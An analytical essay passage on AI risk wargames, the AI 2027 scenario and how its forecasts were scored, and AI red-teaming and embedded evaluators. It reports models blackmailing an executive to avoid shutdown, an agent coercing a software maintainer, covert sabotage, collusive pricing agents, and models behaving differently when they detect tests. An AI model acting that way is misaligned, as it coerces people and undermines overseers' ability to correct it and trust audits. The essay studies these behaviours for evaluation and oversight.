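Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got a character that would put its own survival before humanity's good. He pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. RAND avoided this difficulty by making its rogue agents silent, but its players, given no motives to reason about, asked for a psychological analysis of the machine. Neither design solves the problem that nobody at the table knows how such a system would behave.

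The premises can also determine who wins. A player in two of the project's games reported opposite results. In one game, the US government was unusually alarmed about AI and unusually competent. It led an agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had that role but lacked the leverage to get a pause, and the AIs won easily. Two games prove nothing about the real world, but comparing them shows players which assumption to argue about.

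The Canadian exercise of March 2025 was closer to a scenario workshop than to a game. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day discussing five possible situations in 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, bases these situations on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They range from one in which progress stalls to one in which somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

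As in *Global Trends*, the organisers set likelihood aside and asked participants to consider what they would do if each scenario occurred. They chose scenarios to highlight neglected risks, so the proportion of frightening ones is not a measure of the actual danger. Their recommendations include preventing anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The think tank's AI initiative exists to promote international governance of AI, and international cooperation is the suggested response to three of the five scenarios. Cooperation may well be the right response, but the same organisation wrote the scenarios, hosted the discussion and drafted the conclusions, and it noted that participants did not necessarily agree with those conclusions.

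### What such exercises can establish

Research on role-playing gives these exercises some support. In a study published in 2002, Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked how they would end. People who used only their judgement were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When other participants, mostly students, acted out the parties' roles, the outcome matched the real one in 64% of cases. Playing a role may reveal pressures that are hard to see from outside. But Green's participants played human beings in conflicts that had already happened, so his result supports using exercises to learn how governments might treat each other after an AI disaster, but not to predict the disaster or the AI's next move.

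What a game can show also depends on its purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Elizabeth Bartels, who studies wargames. Some games explore how the parts of a policy problem relate, while others compare decisions under different conditions, produce new options, or judge players' performance against a standard. The Day After exercises are mainly exploratory. They can show that officials would need to know who launched an attack, but not that a particular attribution programme would work.

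Researchers need a comparison for that, and none of these AI exercises seems to have had a control group. Wargames can include one. In a series published in 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues varied whether teams had a cyber weapon against their opponent's nuclear command system, a weakness in their own system, both, or neither. RAND has proposed a similar but smaller test, running the Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. If those players still could not agree on what to do, faster attribution would look less urgent.

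Evidence on learning has the same weakness. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally reported greater knowledge and confidence, but it found much less evidence on whether their organisations later coped better with a real emergency. That confidence could even be harmful if the next crisis differs from the exercise. Adler wrote that his simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, but the experiments on imagined events suggest that two hours in a vivid scenario could change people's minds whether or not the scenario is likely.

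The designers do not claim to measure how likely their scenarios are. Girven described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues gave no probability for their scenario. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were running day-after exercises of their own. Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, complained that journalists still treat such scenarios as evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because serious people are rehearsing for it. He also argued that the companies' real audience is Congress.

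Lawson's history gives some reason for caution. In 1996 RAND published a Day After study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. Lawson observed in October 2026 that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the current war. RAND had not predicted that such attacks would work, but American officials rehearsed some version of that story for thirty years, and they might have spent some of the time on other dangers. Lawson accepts that planning for uncertain events is necessary.

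The people who pay for the exercises often have views about AI as well. The donors behind RAND's series include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But donors can affect which questions get asked even if they don't influence the findings. Similarly, Intelligence Rising's conference games took place at meetings of effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI.

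The exercises also produce fewer new ideas than their format suggests. RAND's staff thought of the uncontrolled agents, and the players reacted to them. This is useful if officials would otherwise never consider the possibility, but they still depend on the designers to choose the crisis. Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom, yet its government teams often struggled to devise inventive policies. An organiser could instead have one group play the first turn and then write the second turn for another group, which would at least show whether players can think of something the designers missed.

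### From the table to the budget

The modest June 2024 exercise is the clearest case of an AI exercise changing a government's plans. In January 2025 CISA published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, and said it had used lessons from that exercise and a second one in September 2024. CISA had meant to write a playbook anyway, so the exercises probably improved it but were not the reason it exists. No government seems to have publicly credited RAND's series, Intelligence Rising or the Canadian workshop with a new budget or rule, though governments do not always say why they change their plans, and some of these exercises are recent.

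Older exercises suggest what may determine whether a rehearsal leads to change in time. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, hackers from the National Security Agency broke into the Pentagon's networks. In February 1998 teenagers did much the same without permission, and that December the Pentagon created a task force to defend its networks. Officials had seen the weakness demonstrated on their own computers, and a real intrusion soon confirmed it. In 2019 the US health department spent months rehearsing a flu pandemic that began in China. Its draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of equipment, but Covid-19 arrived within months, before the government had fixed either problem.

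A task force or a stockpile takes money and time, but the thresholds that officials wanted in Germany, the Netherlands and France would cost very little. For example, a ministry could decide now to require a cabinet meeting if AI-assisted attacks close a certain number of hospitals for a day, and name the official who has to call it.

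## Written scenarios of AI's future and how they have been scored

A crisis exercise usually leaves little more than notes. A written scenario can reach many more people, and if it includes dates, anyone can check them later. The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April of that year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it.

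In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Along the way, staff find signs that one of their models is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months and narrowly succeed in making their AI safe.

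### How the writers built one detailed story

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher with some record of successful forecasting. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that ran to 2026 and correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He admitted in the launch post for *AI 2027* that he had meant to continue the earlier scenario up to AGI but "chickened out".

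His team wrote the new scenario one period at a time, starting with the first few months, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The team also published forecasts of computing power, AI's goals, the date of automated programming and the speed of progress after that. Eli Lifland, another author, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *50* (2026) that these forecasts were only partly the source of the story's dates. The team did the work on computing power early and built it into the story. The forecasts of dates came late, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explained the team's reasoning.

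Lifland favored telling one story in detail because people who said AI might take over had rarely worked through how it would happen, and because a concrete account gives critics something specific to dispute. He also thought more people would finish a story than an abstract argument. He accepted that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but still thought the detail was worthwhile.

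A story that follows the most likely event at each step can be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%, so the story would probably have too few surprises. Lifland thought his team should have included more, although critics would then have singled them out for criticism.

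A single story also shows little about which assumptions matter. In January 2026 the group published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* as a partial remedy. It keeps the original dates, but OpenBrain's rivals are only a month behind and its dangerous model resists being shut down. These two changes lead to a very different plot. Readers can learn more about the effect of competition by comparing the two stories than by reading either alone, though they would learn more if the writers had changed one thing at a time.

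### How the early predictions turned out

The authors mostly scored themselves by pace. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the world takes nine, the world is moving at 67% of the scenario's speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%.

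An overall figure like this hides large differences between kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | In the scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best model scores 85% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% | Much too fast |
| Capability | By late 2025 a leading model could substantially help someone design a bioweapon | OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official risk levels for biology | Roughly right |
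| Date | A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Four months early |
| Date | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Too slow |
| Company conduct | The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
| Company conduct | By mid-2026 the leader can keep out major criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Leading companies were not secure against their own AI agents | Probably wrong |
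| Government conduct | China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it | Probably wrong |
| AI behaviour | No unprompted incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023–24 | In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts | Disputed |
| AI behaviour | In 2027 a model pursues its own long-term goals against its developer | – | Open |

The scenario was much more accurate about technology and money than about what companies and governments would do. This is to be expected, since there was a trend in computing power to extend but none for predicting a decision in Beijing. However, the risk depends heavily on such decisions, and a committee's vote determines which of the scenario's endings occurs.

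Claims about AI behaviour are the hardest to score. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong. A scenario writer could partly avoid this problem by predicting the result of a specific test, such as one that measures how often a model sabotages its work when it believes nobody is watching.

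Numerical scores can be misleading. In the February grading, one of the most important measures, how much AI speeds up AI research, had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. When the blog Second Thoughts cited this figure against the scenario, Kokotajlo replied that his team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, before the story began. The rise since then was close to what they had expected, but from a lower starting point. His explanation is reasonable, but it means that the team overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

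Others have also graded the scenario. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that its predictions for summer 2025 were running about a month late, and warned that these were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 predictions, reported after a year that the predicted risks were arriving before the predicted capabilities.

A scenario's accuracy is best judged against other forecasts, because nearly everyone has found AI hard to predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed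 $100 billion in July. But Todd took the scenario's overall pace from its authors, so his ranking is not fully independent.

AI advanced in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* had predicted that AI would still not be producing important scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2027, except by accident. Lifland agreed that this was more likely than not, and called his own scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed of progress.

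All these scores concern the scenario's earlier, less dramatic events. Nobody can yet grade the leap to superintelligence in late 2027, the AI's hidden goals or the takeover. If a believer in the scenario and a sceptic both expected AI agents to improve at programming in 2025, that improvement doesn't favour either view. Second Thoughts argued that the rival views make similar predictions until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be evidence before then, but people would have to look for it carefully.

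### Four changes of date

The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI to arrive, or close to it. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades may have a median well after 2030. The authors added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction.

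Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2027 when he began writing the scenario and 2028 when it appeared. He later pushed the forecast back to about 2030. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

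In November the group changed its forecasts far more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put AI's effect on that pace five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%.

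Marcus's announcement was premature, but the forecast dates moved so much in eighteen months that there is reason not to take any one of them too seriously. The November change rests largely on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also want AI companies to pause, which gives them a motive to stress short timelines, but they published later dates when they thought the evidence supported them.

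### Criticism of the models, the detail and the missing slow paths

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecasts behind the scenario. One forecast used METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about 4. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 5 / 0.1 = 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether AI starts with one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks. The result depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve, and much less on the data than a reader would think. A graph that the authors had shared also contained an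 error.

titotal objected more generally to attaching a weak model to a gripping story and treating the result as rigorous research. Lifland accepted some of the technical faults and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. He had not fully trusted the model himself. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, and he chose 2030 because he expected it to contain mistakes nobody had found.

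The critique of the reasoning still stands, even though progress has been faster than most people expected, because a forecaster can get a date nearly right with a bad model. The authors' improved model erred on the slow side. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied.

Marcus complained that the scenario's flourishes reminded him of a thriller. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed that vivid detail can make an unlikely story convincing. Few readers will remember which details the authors considered doubtful. Lifland told Filan that the team thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of an AI having the particular goals they gave their fictional one. He himself thought an AI with the wrong goals was less than 50% likely to kill everyone. Printing figures like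 these beside the main turning points would have made the story somewhat less suspenseful but much easier to evaluate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month as *AI 2027*. They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people, companies and laws adapt slowly even when the technology advances quickly. Neither ending of *AI 2027* describes such gradual change, and even its "slowdown" ending delays superintelligence by only a few months.

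The authors replied, in effect, that others should write the slower scenarios. They had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by the entries. The two camps later co-wrote an article agreeing that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until much stronger systems arrive. Events since then partly support both sides. Capabilities and revenue have grown much faster than a sceptic would have guessed, but Todd found no large effect on total output or employment so far.

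It is harder to tell whether the scenario has changed any decision. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites an interview in which Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause, because China might not. The arms race in the scenario may have strengthened that worry. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Scenario sets from governments

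Governments have generally preferred to publish several scenarios at once. For the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one, developers release powerful but unpredictable open-source models, and accidents and misuse follow. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress is modest and users lose interest. A 2026 OECD paper described four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

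CFG, a European think tank, worked on its set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It started from 25 factors that could shape AI's development and revised the scenarios as the technology changed.

A set of scenarios lets a minister ask whether a policy would still make sense if AI progress stalled, which *AI 2027* gives no reason to consider. It also avoids staking an official body's reputation on one frightening story. But the British government's set has no probabilities, so it cannot be scored, just as the *Global Trends* scenarios could not. AI has already gone well beyond "AI Disappoints", but this does not count as a forecasting error because the government never said how likely that scenario was.

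The OECD's four paths would be easy to turn into forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. A forecaster could define stalled progress as an average rise of less than 5 points a year, slowing progress as 5–12, continuing progress as 12–18 and accelerating progress as anything above that. If a ministry gave the four paths chances of 5%, 20%, 50% and 25%, and progress accelerated, its Brier score would be about 0.86 on the version that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Calling all four paths equally likely would have scored 0.75. The ministry would have learned that its confidence in the existing trend had made its forecast less accurate.

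Outsiders can also add scoring rules to a scenario that was published without them. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay series of the same name, which forecast AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of the series' eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and the other four open or too early to grade. The grader also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict, which limits the temptation to reinterpret a prediction later.

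### Conditional questions

Conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens first, suit scenarios well because a scenario is largely a chain of claims about what will follow from earlier events. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of superintelligence within a year of a company automating all its programming, without agreeing on when that automation will happen.

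The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, has tried to find the conditional questions that matter most for AI risk. In a 2024 study, its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about which events before 2100 would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction with and without each event. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

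An invented example shows what "informative" means. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI will copy itself out of a company's control by 2030. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 23% if this happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't, which is consistent with her current estimate because 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5. On average, the answer would move her estimate by 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. A question about next year's test scores might move it by only half a point. The first question is therefore more informative, and an agency that can watch only a few things should watch for an AI copying itself out of a company's control.

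The result is promising, but it depends on eight people's predictions of how their own views would change, and people may not change their minds as they expect. In a related study that year, the institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, they had found no question about the years before 2030 whose answer they expected to close more than a small part of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about the longer term.

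Conditional forecasts have two other weaknesses. If the first event never happens, nobody can score the forecast. Since August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so they can never be shown wrong if governments slow it down. A conditional forecast also does not show that the first event would cause the second. Forecasters might put the risk of catastrophe higher with a pause than without one simply because governments would pause only after something alarming.

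### Scenarios written by language models

Language models may not easily fix the shortage of imagination that worried the 9/11 Commission. A model can write a thousand scenarios in an afternoon, but experiments suggest that many would be the same. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, a model generated 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The study's 79 expert reviewers judged the model's best ideas more novel than those of 49 human experts. But when other researchers carried out the projects in a follow-up, ratings of the model's ideas fell much more than ratings of the human ones.

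Switching between models may not add much variety. Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they repeatedly asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described it as a river or a weaver. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser also found that writers who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that resembled one another more than the stories of writers who worked alone. A red cell whose members all consult the same model could lose the variety it was created to provide.

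These experiments used older models, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so it can produce new ideas. But nobody can check a story about 2030 the way mathematicians can check a proof and discard it if it is wrong. Models' training data probably includes *AI 2027* and the many discussions of it, so an AI-written scenario about a stolen model and a race with China may only repeat that material.

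Nobody seems to have tested whether language models can imagine AI failures that experts have overlooked. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends before some surprising incident, ask it for several hundred scenarios, and see whether any resembles what happened. People who didn't know about the incident would have to pick out the most serious scenarios before the comparison, since one of several hundred will probably come close by chance.

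## Red-teaming AI models compared with imagining new threats

An AI red team can try to make a real model misbehave, while scenario writers can only describe one that does. AI red-teaming shares its name with the military and intelligence practice of playing the enemy, but it works differently. An AI red team usually gets a system and a list of harms, and searches for ways the system could cause them. A red cell such as the CIA's starts without a list and looks for harms nobody has named.

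The FAA's red team, which smuggled weapons past airport screeners before September 11, worked from a list of forbidden items. The rules allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a screener who caught every forbidden item could still have let an armed hijacker through. The FAA also could not have learned from any number of checkpoint trials what a hijacker might want to do with the aircraft.

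### How a campaign works

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and has described the team's process in unusual detail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations the team had carried out by October 2024.

The team first asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that helps novelists is much less risky than the same model summarising patients' records. The team then considers what damage could result and works backwards to how it could happen. Microsoft's team recommends this order because testers who start from a method of attack are less likely to find problems that matter outside the laboratory.

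The harms fall broadly into security harms, such as stolen data, and safety harms, such as hate speech or replies that encourage self-harm. For each harm, the team decides whom to imitate. This may be a scammer or an ordinary user, because a chatbot can also hurt someone who never tried to misuse it. In one operation, Microsoft's testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, in long conversations with a chatbot.

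Testers probe AI models by hand and with software. Microsoft's PyRIT generates many variations of a test, sends them to the system and scores the replies. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000. Testers who run ten trials will miss the problem 99% of the time, while testers who run 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time.

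Another model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable on medicine or weapons, where Microsoft's team has needed specialists. Grading is also harder than in ordinary computer security because people disagree about what counts as harmful, so graders need detailed written rules.

The red team then reports what it tried and what went wrong. At Microsoft, the product's engineers make the fixes, and the red team may attack the system again, since a fix can create a new weakness. The company put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing.

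The findings were often mundane. Simple attacks frequently worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model's safeguards were much weaker for images than for text. In a video-processing product, the testers found an outdated component that could have exposed internal systems, an ordinary security flaw outside the AI model. They also tested an image generator for stereotypes by asking for secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, making 50 images for each request, and labelling them by hand.

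| | AI red-teaming | Red cell |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular model or product | Anything that might threaten the country or organisation |
| Starting point | Access to the system and a list of harms | A doubt about what everyone assumes |
| Output | Failures that others can reproduce, with some idea of how often they occur | Short papers about possibilities |
| Measure of success | Testers find serious failures, and find fewer after the fixes | A decision-maker examines a danger that he or she would have ignored |
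| Typical blind spot | Harms outside the list or outside the system | Whether the danger is likely, or even possible |

AI red-teaming is far more rigorous than a red cell's analysis, because a colleague can repeat a test and count the failures. But a red cell is better at raising possibilities, because nobody has told it where to look.

Microsoft's red team sometimes imagines new threats too. When models became more persuasive, its testers wondered whether one could run a scam by itself. They connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and showed that it could serve as an automated con artist. The idea came from a new ability rather than an existing list of threats. Fraud is an old harm, but the possibility that a machine could commit it in thousands of conversations at once was new.

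### What a clean result leaves open

Even for a harm on the list, a test that finds no failures only limits how common they can be. If testers see no failure in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they may not.

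The same 3,000 trials may provide no evidence about a harm nobody tested for. This is one reason *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) treats checking a product's safety and guarding against strategic surprise as different but overlapping tasks.

AI systems that each pass their tests can also do harm together. For example, twenty shops might each use an AI agent to set prices, and each agent might obey the law in testing. Once the agents compete, each could learn that cutting its price provokes the others to cut theirs. They would then all keep prices high, and customers would pay more. A red team that examined the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, because no agent would have said anything harmful.

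Other harms depend on how society uses a model. A tutoring chatbot might give excellent answers while its pupils gradually stop learning to write. Testers could read every answer and still not discover that the pupils had stopped learning.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. The paper recommends also examining the whole system, including its users and surroundings, from the decision to build it onwards. This would bring AI red-teaming closer to a red cell, but findings about the whole system will usually be less certain, because a tester can't repeat a school year the way they can repeat a conversation 3,000 times.

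A few years ago, people did not agree on what AI red-teaming meant. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature, and found major unanswered questions about what it was and what role it could play in regulation. They thought that red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater". They offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Evaluators have since become more open about their working conditions, but their access still varies widely.

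### Invitations to look beyond the list

In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) asked the public to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models and to describe the most unusual catastrophic misuse that was still probable. Entrants could pick a category the company was already tracking or suggest another. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credit to use its models.

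OpenAI received hundreds of contest entries in half a dozen languages. It reported that roughly 70% of entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. Personalised persuasion was the first of the four categories in the post announcing the contest. The entrants may have been right to worry about it, but most of them named a risk OpenAI had already listed, even though they were free to name any.

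The winning entries were more varied. One described causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, another tampering with patients' doses of medicine, and a third crashing planes by interfering with their radio communications. OpenAI wrote that the contest had helped it find new types of risk, but did not say which entries were new to it or had led to a new test. Because the call specified a malicious actor, entrants had little reason to describe a disaster that nobody intended.

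Later efforts gave outsiders more freedom to choose their methods than their subjects. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories apply their own methods. But for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, they tested familiar subjects such as deception, offensive hacking and long periods of autonomous work.

Simulations can produce more surprising results, because researchers write the situation but not the model's response. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to an invented company's email and found that some would blackmail an executive to stop him from shutting them down. At the time, Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use.

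Its researchers ran a broader study in the summer of 2026, using models from six developers. They imagined workplaces where a misbehaving agent could plausibly do harm and simulated them with Petri, an automated auditing tool. According to Cyber Magazine (2026), they then searched for "interesting failures" and estimated how often these occurred. The misbehaviour they studied included covert sabotage, helping with fraud and deliberately mislabelling data.

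By then something similar had happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing graphs. When one of the library's maintainers rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The simulations had shown that agents might coerce people before this case became public, which is a success for exploratory testing. Researchers and novelists had imagined machines defying their owners for decades, but the simulations added evidence that existing models would do such a thing, at least in some circumstances.

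Red-teaming results are much weaker evidence of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers build these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so a model that sabotages its work in 5% of simulations will not sabotage 5% of its work in an ordinary office. Tests can also underestimate misbehaviour, because models sometimes recognise them. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

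AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, during automated audits. They concluded that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company had published almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to trust an audit that finds no problems.

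Anthropic has also tested its audits, by training three versions of a model to sabotage the company's work and checking whether an audit would reveal this. Such trials can measure how well auditors detect failures that colleagues have planted, but not how well they detect failures nobody has thought of, because no one can plant those.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this was too late. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the problem had arisen much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually tested. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Apollo,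 which evaluates models for deception and sabotage, had a stake in the argument because it wanted to do the embedded evaluation itself, but testing only the final model can't catch a failure that happens earlier in development.

METR had already moved in this direction in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable models at the time.

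In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access comparable to its own staff's. The arrangement aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

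OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably, judging by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable condition |
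|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
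| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's assignment is the most open-ended of the four because it includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, but METR can search for them in only one training run.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people,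 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The dispute over conversations matters a great deal for imagination because employees, as Von Arx said, "tell you what you're missing." A worried engineer may know of an oddity that no test records, and an evaluator who reads only test results will not hear about it.

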